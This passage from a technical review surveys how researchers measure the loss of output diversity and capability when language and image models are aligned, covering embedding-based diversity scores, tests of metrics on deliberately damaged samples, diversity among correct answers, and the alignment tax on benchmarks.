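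The team's own method, Darling, replaces the 4-gram bonus with one based on a classifier of meaning. It raised the smaller Llama model to 5.49 distinct answers, partly because Darling's classifier learned from the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's. The maths results are more independent evidence. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 tries was 61.0% with Darling, 54.5% with the 4-gram bonus and 53.4% with ordinary GRPO.

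Grouping by meaning also requires deciding which differences count. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning in the answer, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The Darling version named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation. These count as three distinct answers if only the shop's name matters, but as four if the reasons matter too, because the two Bellroy answers gave different reasons.

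### What the embedding can distinguish

Scores based on embeddings can only measure differences that the embedding preserves. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine image embeddings on real images by finding the closest training image to each test image, then counting how many different training images were matched. With all nine embeddings, the count was far lower than random matching would produce, because many test images shared the same closest match. This makes real images look less diverse than they are. The paper corrects for this by dividing the score of generated images by the score of real images under the same embedding.

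An embedding that works for one kind of image can also fail on another. The team found that when at least five of the nine embeddings agreed on an image's closest match, CLIP agreed with them for 90% of ImageNet photographs but only 46% of chest X-rays. For text, Su and colleagues found that an embedding designed to capture style couldn't detect differences in topic. Mean pairwise distance also worked better with some embeddings of meaning than with others.

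Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the Vendi score with recall and their own Image Retrieval Score, which both use real images as a reference. The Image Retrieval Score estimates the share of training images that would be the closest match for at least one generated image if the model produced unlimited images. The table shows the results for four ImageNet generators.

| Generator | Recall | Image Retrieval Score | Vendi score |
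|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 0.21 | 0.16 | 126.9 |
| DiT (512 pixels) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 129.0 |
| MAR-H | 0.72 | 0.64 | 81.4 |
| EDM-2-XXL | 0.71 | 0.75 | 82.5 |

The two generators with the highest Vendi scores covered the least of the real data. Recall and the Vendi score both used Inception embeddings, so the choice of embedding can't fully explain the disagreement. A likely reason is that the images came from 1,000 classes. If a generator makes every dog look like a typical dog and every bus like a typical bus, the classes become easier to tell apart, which can raise the Vendi score of the whole set. But the images within each class become more alike, which lowers recall. Preference training could do the same to an image model, so a higher Vendi score across prompts doesn't rule out a collapse in diversity within each prompt.

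### Nonsense counts as variety

A model that types random characters would get nearly perfect diversity scores. Less extreme errors also raise a base model's score, so removing them can look like a loss of diversity. Suppose 6 of a base model's 16 answers are unrelated pieces of nonsense, and the other 10 are 5 good ideas given twice each. If similarity is 1 for the same idea and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score is 10.4. If the aligned model gives 8 good ideas twice each, its score is 8. The score has fallen by 23%, although the number of good ideas has risen from 5 to 8.

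Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting a quality measure next to the Vendi score for this reason. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) combines the two by measuring diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold.

### Patterns that general scores miss

Sixteen stories with different characters, settings and topics can have embeddings that are far apart even if they all open with someone waking up and end with a reconciliation. A general score combines all the differences it measures, so large differences in topic can hide the loss of another kind of variety, such as variety in plot.

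*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined two such patterns in creative writing: the emotional arc (how the mood changes over a story) and the type of opening. It reports that both collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those methods by general scores of wording and embeddings. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data implicitly favours certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this bias.

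Even a weak preference can have a large effect under the KL-penalised objective. If half of a model's stories end happily and a happy ending raises the reward by 0.1, the optimal model at β = 0.05 ends 88% of its stories happily. A bonus for varied wording or topics may not prevent this, since stories can differ in both and still have the same kind of ending.

Variety can also disappear within a single story. *Narrative Flattening* measured this by embedding each sentence, calculating the distances between neighbouring sentences, and dividing the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. The ratio is high when a story dwells on one subject and then changes abruptly, and low when it moves on at a steady pace. An embedding of the whole story doesn't capture this variation in pace.

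For stories from *The New Yorker*, the value was 0.105 in the human endings. It was 8% lower in the base model's continuations, 15% lower in the SFT model's and 22% lower in the final model's. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity also became rarer, and neutral sentences more common. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later models were also instructed to continue it, so the drop between the base and SFT models may partly reflect the change of prompt. The SFT and later models received the same prompts, so the further drop, from 15% to 22% below the human value, is better evidence that training had an effect.

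## Which metrics notice a loss that was planted on purpose?

A change in an aligned model's recall or FID can't show whether the metric is right, because nobody knows how much diversity the model really lost. Researchers therefore test metrics on samples they have damaged themselves. They know exactly what they removed or added, so they can check whether a metric moves in the right direction and by enough. No common metric passes all these tests. The most popular ones miss some kinds of damage that alignment could plausibly cause, including a moderate loss of spread and a drop in the share of less common outputs.

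### How to plant a defect

In a typical test, researchers randomly split a dataset into two halves, keep one as the reference and alter the other. They might delete a class of images, make several classes rarer, pull every sample towards the average, or replace some samples with outliers or copies. They compare the halves repeatedly as they make the alteration more severe, and also with no alteration to measure the noise floor.

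A test that plants one defect can easily introduce a second by accident. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, ran such tests on embeddings of music, audio and images. In one test, they deleted half of a cluster and refilled the set to keep its size constant. Refilling it with repeats of the remaining samples turned 8% to 10% of the set into duplicates. Two sensitive versions of the MMD test detected duplicates at that rate in every run, even when nothing was missing from the cluster. Refilling the set this way could therefore make the tests appear to detect the missing half of the cluster when they had detected only the duplicates.

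Deleting samples without replacing them causes a different problem for recall, which can rise because the balls around the remaining samples grow. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated medical scans, warns about this reversal. The paper set the pass criteria for its own test in advance. As the share of deleted images rose from 0% to 80%, the score had to fall almost without exception and vary by at least 0.05. But the test deleted images in random order, which mostly shrinks the set rather than removing a particular kind of image.

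### Twelve metrics and thirty tests

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics. Besides precision and recall, and density and coverage, they included four variants:

- Probabilistic precision and recall replace the yes-or-no balls with a graded estimate of whether a sample belongs.
- Precision cover and recall cover are meant to ignore regions with very little probability.
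- Symmetric precision and recall take the lower of two versions of each score.
- Integrated α-precision and β-recall draw one large ball around a chosen share of the samples.

The data were artificial, mostly bell-shaped clouds of 1,000 points, so the right answer was known. The 15 checks included shifting a cloud, changing its spread, adding an outlier, deleting clusters one at a time and thinning several clusters at once. Most checks contained more than one test, for a total of 30 tests per metric. Fourteen tested whether the metric broadly behaved as it should, 13 tested whether it gave values near 0 or 1 in extreme cases, and three concerned sample size and units of measurement.

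A program decided each result using written criteria. In the thinning check, the reference has ten clusters and the altered set gradually loses nine of them. To pass the behaviour test, a diversity metric must end at least 0.2 below its starting value and have already fallen by 0.1 shortly before the nine clusters vanish. To pass the values test, it must start within 0.05 of 1. It must meet these criteria in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

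| Pair | Fidelity metric: passes out of 30 | Diversity metric: passes out of 30 | Diversity metric: behaviour passes out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 | 5 |

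Coverage's high total comes mostly from the tests of exact values, which matter less when comparing two models. The two checks that remove clusters are the most relevant to comparing a base model with its aligned version. Only coverage and probabilistic recall passed both for behaviour. Ordinary recall passed when clusters disappeared one at a time but failed when nine were thinned together, which fits the earlier finding by Naeem and colleagues. Integrated β-recall failed both checks.

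All 12 metrics failed the behaviour test in which two distributions differ greatly in one dimension and are identical in up to 1,000 others. Most use ordinary distances, in which the identical dimensions outweigh the one that differs. The metrics could likewise miss the loss in an aligned model whose stories all end happily but vary in everything else.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed and that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They advise choosing metrics based on which defects matter for the task, and computing several if more than one is suitable.

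### Are the tests fair?

Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that artificial clouds are nothing like real data by arguing that simple data isolate one problem at a time, and that a metric which fails on them is unlikely to work on anything harder. They also argue that, although some checks may be irrelevant or faulty, one would have to discard a great many before any metric passed nearly all the rest. They accept the more serious objection that an imperfect metric can still be useful, but argue that a real dataset probably contains several of these difficulties at once, any one of which could make a score uninformative.

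An example in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) supports the first reply. Images from one generator trained on CIFAR-10 had a density of 2.47, which looks excellent, but the balls around 48,373 of the 50,000 real images contained no generated images. The balls around four unusual real images were so large that each contained more than 10,000 generated images. Capping the size of the balls reduced density to 0.00.

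They also reran the 30 tests. Seven of the 360 results changed because the program drew different random numbers in each session, but the overall picture held. Some failures were very narrow, such as that of their own diversity metric, Clipped Coverage, which scored 0.947 where it needed 0.95. They also dispute the criterion of another test, in which the generated set first covers all five real clusters and then adds five invented ones, and a diversity metric has to stay high. The set always has 1,000 samples, so the invented clusters take samples away from the real ones, and a metric that measures how well each region is supplied with samples ought to fall. The number of tests a metric passes therefore depends partly on how one defines "diversity".

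### Detecting, ranking and diagnosing a change

Chen separates three tasks that people often expect to do with one number. Detecting means deciding whether two distributions differ by more than chance. Ranking means giving a worse score to the more severe change. Diagnosing means identifying the direction of the change, such as whether the outputs have become too alike or too scattered. ZID, Chen's test from the discussion of MMD, therefore reports a p-value, a severity score and a label for the direction.

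The next table shows how often several metrics detected a planted change in CIFAR-10 images. Each set had 200 images, and the metrics used Inception embeddings. With no change, each metric would give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| Planted change | ZID | FID | KID | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 97% | 8% | 6% | 96% | 68% | 18% |
| Two of ten classes deleted | 85% | 93% | 88% | 6% | 10% | 86% |
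| Average shifted | 91% | 67% | 97% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Noise added to every embedding | 68% | 7% | 7% | 86% | 26% | 39% |

FID and KID detect deleted classes well but rarely detect a small loss of spread at this sample size. Coverage's results depend on the dataset. When Chen deleted half of the 200 classes in a second image collection, coverage detected the loss only 33% of the time. With 1,000 samples of simulated 100-dimensional data, FID detected a 5% loss of spread 75% of the time, but KID still detected it only 8% of the time.

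FID did even worse at ranking. When Chen compared mildly and severely narrowed sets, FID gave the severely narrowed set the worse score in only 27% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The likely reason is FID's sample-size bias, which favours narrower sets. KID ranked 64% of the pairs correctly, and ZID ranked 100% correctly. FID and KID also barely responded when up to half of a set consisted of slightly altered copies of other samples and its mean and covariance had been restored.

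Images can get a good FID without looking anything like photographs. In an extreme example, Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. An ordinary generator would not produce such images unless someone optimised it for FID.

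In Chen's guidance tests, DiT's FID for one ImageNet class was 42.6 at a guidance strength of 1, 37.4 at 2 and 64.0 at 8. ZID correctly showed that the images were too scattered at 1 and too alike at 8, which FID alone can't show. Precision and recall together also show this here, since precision rose from 0.62 to 0.89 between strengths 1 and 8 while recall fell from 0.77 to 0.03.

Chen recommends pairing a calibrated test with a measure of direction. That advice is sound even for those who don't use ZID, which so far has been tested mainly by its inventor. FID was better than ZID at finding deleted classes, and KID was better at finding shifts, so ZID's advantage is its breadth. Its label can also be inconclusive, as it was for one diffusion model where ZID's components gave conflicting directions.

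Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used larger sets, mostly of 780 samples, and confirmed KID's weakness. KID detected a 10% loss of spread in at most 6 of 20 runs. They also shrank every cluster towards its own centre, which makes similar outputs more alike without moving the average. The Fréchet distance detected this shrinkage in every run, while KID detected a weak version in at most 2 of 20 runs and a stronger version in at most half.

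Thinning was harder to detect. When the researchers deleted half of the largest cluster, KID detected the loss because the average moved. When they chose the cluster whose loss moved the average least, KID and three other kernel tests detected it in at most 7 of 50 runs, and the Fréchet distance in at most 4 of 20. In a test on music, KID also missed outliers that made up 2% of the set. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend reporting any kernel distance with the sample size and the changes the metric can detect at that size.

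### Nearly empty regions that count as covered

One generated sample can lie in many reference balls, so a few samples can make a large region look covered. *CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter count that pairs reference samples with generated samples inside their balls, using each sample at most once and making as many pairs as possible. Capacity-aware coverage is the share of reference samples that have a partner.

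In the earlier example on a line, the reference has cats at 0, 1 and 2 and dogs at 10, 11 and 12, and every ball has radius 1. Suppose a model produces cats at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 but only one dog, at 11. That dog lies in all three dog balls, so coverage is 1.00. But it can be paired with only one real dog, so only four of the six real points have a partner and capacity-aware coverage is 0.67. The difference of 0.33 measures the shortage of dogs. Two of the six generated points, both cats, have no partner, so the excess score is also 0.33.

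The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by gradually moving samples from nine classes into the tenth. It defined the correct score as the share of the distribution still properly supplied, which fell from 1 to 0.1. A similar test used seven artificial clusters. A third test replaced some of the generated images with images from outside the reference classes. The table gives the average distance from the correct score.

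| Metric | Artificial clusters thinned | CIFAR-10 classes thinned | CIFAR-10 images replaced by outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

Clipped Coverage does nearly as well because it counts the generated samples in each ball, up to a limit, and then corrects the score so that it falls in proportion to the damage. Either metric is better than ordinary coverage if alignment may have made some outputs rarer without eliminating them.

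Capacity-aware coverage still needs its companion score for excess. When strong guidance made DiT's images more concentrated, capacity-aware coverage improved from 0.786 to 0.826, because more images fell close to real ones. Only the excess score reflected the concentration, rising from 0.042 to 0.145. If a base model were the reference, capacity-aware coverage would also count wanted changes as losses. In the four-output example, its ideal value for the aligned model would be 0.755, even if C and D were errors. The paper tested it only on images and artificial data, so its usefulness for text is unknown.

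### From planted defects to aligned models

Alignment rarely removes just one mode from a model. It can change the style, remove errors and make many kinds of output slightly rarer, all at once. A metric that detects each of these changes when it occurs alone may not show which one moved the score when they occur together. A large difference in style could also easily hide a loss of spread. With Inception embeddings, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that a 10% loss of spread moved KID by 1.1 standard deviations of its noise floor, while the difference between a real generator and its training data moved it by 71.

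Changing a setting in a real generator comes closer to what alignment does. Chen applied truncation, which makes outputs more typical and less varied, to a face generator. The untruncated model served as the reference, as a base model would. Under the strongest truncation, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22 and FID rose from 6 to 58, so both registered the loss. But precision rose from 0.82 to 0.96 and density from 0.96 to 1.94, so judged by those two alone, the model would have seemed to improve.

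Tests with planted losses are less developed for text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) built sets of 20 short pieces about rain, each set with one to ten formats such as haiku, recipes and computer code. Its score measures how unpredictable a piece is to a language model given the others, and it rose steadily from 9.3 bits with one format to 77.8 with ten. But haiku and computer code are easy to tell apart, so the test doesn't show that the score would detect a loss of variety in plot or tone.

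The last table summarises the evidence for four common metrics. "Understated" means the score falls too little, and a dash means none of these tests covers the combination. In the thinning row, the FID result comes from a cluster whose loss barely changed the average. In the row on similar outputs, the recall result comes from Chen's guidance test and the coverage result from the earlier one by Fox and colleagues.

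| Planted defect | FID | KID | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes or clusters deleted | Noticed | Noticed | Depends on the data | Depends on the data |
| Clusters thinned out | Missed | Depends on whether the average moves | Missed | Understated |
| Overall spread reduced | Depends on sample size | Missed | Noticed | Missed |
| Similar outputs made more alike | Noticed | Missed | Noticed | Missed |
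| Outputs replaced by near-copies | Missed | Missed | – | – |
| Outputs replaced by outliers | – | Missed | Understated | Understated |

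## How much of the lost diversity is only the removal of errors?

A diversity score can fall just because alignment removed bad outputs, as in the example with nonsense answers. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among good outputs, researchers measure diversity over all of a model's outputs and again over only the correct ones.

Suppose C and D are wrong in the earlier four-output example. Alignment cut the effective number of outputs from 3.60 to 2.44, but A and B kept their ratio of 4 to 3, so the effective number of correct outputs stayed at 1.98. The entire loss comes from the removal of errors, which raised the share of correct outputs from 70% to 94.5%.

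### Diversity among correct answers

In real models, the removal of errors usually explains only part of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate that part from the rest in their study of Olmo 3. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt. By mean pairwise distance, the finished Think model, which reasons at length before answering, kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished Instruct model, which answers directly, kept 34%. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RL, kept 93%. The team deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so these figures describe only final answers.

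A program can check the answers on six of the tasks. These include GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MATH (harder maths problems), HumanEval and MBPP (programming problems), and IFEval (writing tasks with formal conditions, such as a minimum length). For these tasks the team also computed the mean distance between the correct outputs for each prompt. If diversity falls by 0.10 over all outputs and by 0.06 over the correct ones, they count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as quality control.

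The table shows the results of this calculation for the average scores of the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Real narrowing, from these averages | Real narrowing, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
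| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The tasks that narrowed most are mostly the same in both columns of shares, but the MBPP figures conflict. The reported 38% implies that most of the loss was error removal, while the averages imply that most of it was real. The finished Think model's averages also give about 65% on MBPP, so the reported figure is doubtful.

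The low figure for HumanEval is also doubtful because the base model solved so few problems. It solved only 23 of the 164 at least once in 16 tries, and measuring the distance between correct programs requires at least two for the same problem. Its score of 0.123 therefore comes from at most 23 problems, presumably the easiest. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, so the base model's correct programs may look less varied than they would on the full set. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would be fairer.

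IFEval has the highest share because its errors add little variety. A story that misses its required length can be as sensible as one that meets it, so removing the failures barely changes the score. Because IFEval checks only formal conditions such as length, an irrelevant text can also count as correct. Some of the "real" narrowing on IFEval may therefore be the loss of irrelevant texts.

Measuring the diversity of all answers and of correct answers alone can also show what a single training stage did. After DPO, the Instruct model's answers on GSM8K were 18% less varied than the base model's, but its correct answers were just as varied (0.137 against 0.135). RL then cut the diversity of the correct answers to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so the removal of errors can't explain that drop.

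Even so, a real loss of diversity isn't always harmful. Correct answers to a GSM8K problem differ only in method and wording, so someone who just wants the final number has little use for sixteen versions of the working.

### Errors don't always add variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's answers alike by having the Think models skip the reasoning. The finished model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 75%, but the diversity of its answers barely changed (0.051 to 0.052). On MATH algebra, accuracy fell from 77% to 49% and diversity again stayed almost the same. The additional wrong answers had embeddings close to those of the other answers. The team concludes that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights rather than in the reasoning step.

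They also state that skipping the reasoning did not restore diversity on any of the tasks, but their own figures for summarisation contradict this. On Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. An AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%. Diversity also more than doubled on one of the two sets of news articles, where the judge's preference fell from 97.8% to 49.6%. Much of the recovered diversity therefore probably comes from bad summaries.

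Total diversity can also hide a loss of diversity among correct answers. One RL-Zero model, which had trained on code for longer than the others, solved 66% of HumanEval problems on a single try. Its programs as a whole were slightly more diverse than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the diversity of its correct programs was only 0.071, lower than the finished Instruct model's 0.091.

### Majority voting

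Losing variety makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly. In majority voting, a user draws several answers to one problem and keeps the most common. This helps when the model's wrong answers vary. Suppose two models are each right 56% of the time. The first gives the same answer every time it tries a problem, so voting doesn't improve its accuracy. The second has a 56% chance of being right on each attempt at any problem, and its wrong answers all differ, so voting almost always gives the right answer.

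On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but the finished Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of this difference arises because the Think model could gain at most seven points. Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On MATH algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points to the RL-Zero model's accuracy and 7 to the Think model's.

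Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the RL-Zero model's correct answers, which were twice as varied. But voting compares only final results, so two correct solutions that use different methods count as votes for the same answer. Voting benefits directly from disagreement among the wrong answers. Variety among the correct ones may just be a sign that the errors vary too.

Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it did so for every model, including the base model (from 10.0% to 8.6%). The most common answer was often the misconception.

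### How many different good answers does a user get?

Someone who draws 32 samples may care more about how many different good ones there are than about how varied the good ones are. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures this number directly. For code, the researchers wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe a function's input but not what it should compute. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error and returned a value for every test input, and they treated two programs as the same if they returned identical outputs. The score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

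Aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 scored higher than their base models, and models trained with RL scored higher than those with SFT alone. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more repeats than the SFT models. The researchers measured this by the share of pairs that differ, because the proportion of distinct programs tends to fall as the number of valid ones grows.

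This fits the Olmo 3 results better than it first seems to. Alignment can make valid outputs more alike and still increase the number of distinct ones, because a much larger share of outputs is valid. Whether it does depends on the number of samples. Suppose 25% of a base model's outputs are valid, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, while 94% of the aligned model's outputs are valid but spread over only 20 kinds. With 32 samples, the base model gives about 8 kinds of valid output and the aligned model about 16. With 320 samples, the base model gives about 77 and the aligned model only 20. The study drew 32 samples per task, so its result may not hold for someone who generates thousands of examples as training data.

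The researchers also tested stories, using 100 prompts from WritingPrompts. An AI judge scored the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs of stories. For each pair, effective diversity is the dissimilarity multiplied by both quality scores. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for five models with 8 billion parameters each. Tülu 3 is a family of aligned models built on Llama 3.1.

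| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (base) | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

SFT doubled the effective diversity. DPO and RL then cut dissimilarity by more than half, but the effective score barely changed because quality rose. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta aligned itself, scored below the base model. The paper's statistical summary reports a large advantage for DPO over SFT on stories, but the individual scores don't support it. Both methods average 16.9 across four pairs of models and three kinds of prompt.

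Because the formula counts quality twice, a rise in quality from 58.6 to 90.7 offsets a 58% fall in dissimilarity.

### One answer that contains several

Alignment may also move variety from the set of answers into each answer. If a base model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and its aligned version always sets out both sides, the answers become more alike but each covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this shift and the removal of unhelpful content largely explain the apparent loss of diversity. "Distributional" pluralism means that different samples express different views, and "Overton" pluralism means that one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

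They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, with five samples per question. On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both.

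On the forum questions, the team also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content appeared in the chat model's answer. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful, so the team found little evidence that alignment suppressed useful information.

They also prompted the base model with example answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer to give. On the forum questions, the best of five attempts was nearly as similar to the chat model's answer as two chat answers were to each other (0.33 against 0.34). This suggests that alignment mostly selects behaviour the base model already had, although the summary gave the base model a strong hint.

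Karouzos and colleagues respond that the harmful-collapse view and the quality-control view are both partly right, in proportions that depend on the task. On GSM8K and IFEval, they did find a loss that error removal can't explain. The diversity of short summaries also fell sharply, and merging several answers into one probably doesn't explain that. But on disputed questions they measured how far apart the answers were and, unlike the other study, did not count the positions within each one, so the Olmo models may have made the same shift towards "both".

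The evidence for merging is limited. Lake and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and relied on shared words and GPT-4's judgement. Vocabulary overlap can rise simply because longer answers on one topic use more of the same words. Some kinds of variety can't be merged, since a single story can't have sixteen different plots.

### Too little diversity and too much

So far, any fall in diversity among acceptable outputs has counted as a loss. But a base model can be too varied, and then a fall is an improvement. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare models with a target, which is the diversity of human answers to the same prompt. Their collision ratio is

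R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two human answers match)

If the ratio R is 1, the model's answers are as varied as people's. The model is too narrow if R is above 1 and too dispersed if R is below 1. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so R is 0.82/0.5, or 1.64.

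The team tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the human answers came from members of that group. Three of the four models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth was closest to human diversity.

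Two programs rarely match exactly, so for programming problems the team measured structural similarity instead and used accepted human solutions as the target. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models' programs varied too little, and both Qwen models' programs varied too much. However, the human programs had to be correct, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' excess variety may come from incorrect programs.

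Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. On the surveys, every model came within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples, although a small amount of training first made one Qwen model much narrower. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching chances is at most

√KL(p, q)

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the matching chances differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates people closely enough therefore can't be much more or less varied than they are.

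R can be exactly 1 even when the model misrepresents a group, as when 70% of the group says "yes" and the model says "no" 70% of the time. The study also didn't compare the models with their base versions, so it can't show whether alignment made them too narrow.

### When no answer is correct

Separating errors from real narrowing requires deciding which outputs are acceptable. A test can do this for a program, but not for a poem. If the four outputs in the example are poems, the measured loss depends entirely on which ones the evaluator accepts.

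| Outputs that count as acceptable | Effective number before | Effective number after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0% |
| A, B and C | 2.89 | 2.26 | 22% |
| All four | 3.60 | 2.44 | 32% |

An AI judge can separate errors from valid variety, but if it is biased toward conventional stories, it will rate unusual ones as low in quality. Their loss then counts as quality control, even if readers would have valued them. A judge with the same biases as the reward model would be especially likely to count the narrowing that the reward model caused as quality control.

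A loss of diversity is hard to interpret when there is no standard of correctness, as the results for WritingPrompts show. In the study of Olmo 3, the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the finished Think model, while EAD, which measures diversity of wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Error removal may explain part of the rise in EAD, since base models often get stuck repeating phrases, and part of the fall in diversity of meaning, if the base model's stories strayed from the prompt. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity of meaning, but the AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they had apparently kept its faults too.

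If an evaluator marks one side of a contested question of values as an error, the score will include the evaluator's opinion. The finished Think and Instruct models each kept only 22% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes many such topics. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. An evaluator could find out more by labelling the position each answer takes, as Lake and colleagues did, and comparing those positions with a stated target. That target could be an even-handed account in every answer, or the proportions in which a population holds each view. A model that always presents both sides would meet only the first of these targets.

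## How is a loss of capability measured?

Researchers usually measure a loss of capability by giving a model the same benchmarks before and after alignment and comparing its average scores. The average can hide a large loss in one skill. A score can also fall because the model now refuses some questions or writes its answers in a different format, even though it knows as much as before.

### Mean score before, minus mean score after

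Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, state the measure as a formula. For K benchmarks, with c_k(m) as the score of model m on benchmark k,

C(m) = ( c_1(m) + … + c_K(m) ) / K

tax = C(model before alignment) − C(model after alignment)

A positive tax means the model got worse on average. The team applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO on about 44,000 human judgements of which of two answers was more helpful. The benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and school science, respectively.

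| Benchmark | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 2.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 81.57 | 2.05 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 62.80 | 3.66 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.27 | 8.64 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 70.68 | 9.87 |
| Mean | 76.86 | 71.51 | 5.35 |

IFEval and GSM8K account for more than two thirds of the tax. The starting model was already aligned, so the tax covers only the extra round of training. Models learn to follow formal instructions mostly during alignment, so part of this tax is probably the extra round undoing what earlier alignment taught.

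A tax is easier to judge alongside the benefit of the training. Kim, Lian and colleagues measure that benefit as the rise in preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. Training on all the data raised it by 3.76 points. Training on a selected 5% of the data raised it by 4.61 points and cut the tax to 0.86. However, training on a random 5% cut the tax to 2.09, so most of the reduction came from using less data.

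### What an average can hide

If a model gains 3 points on each of four benchmarks and loses 12 on a fifth, its tax is zero.

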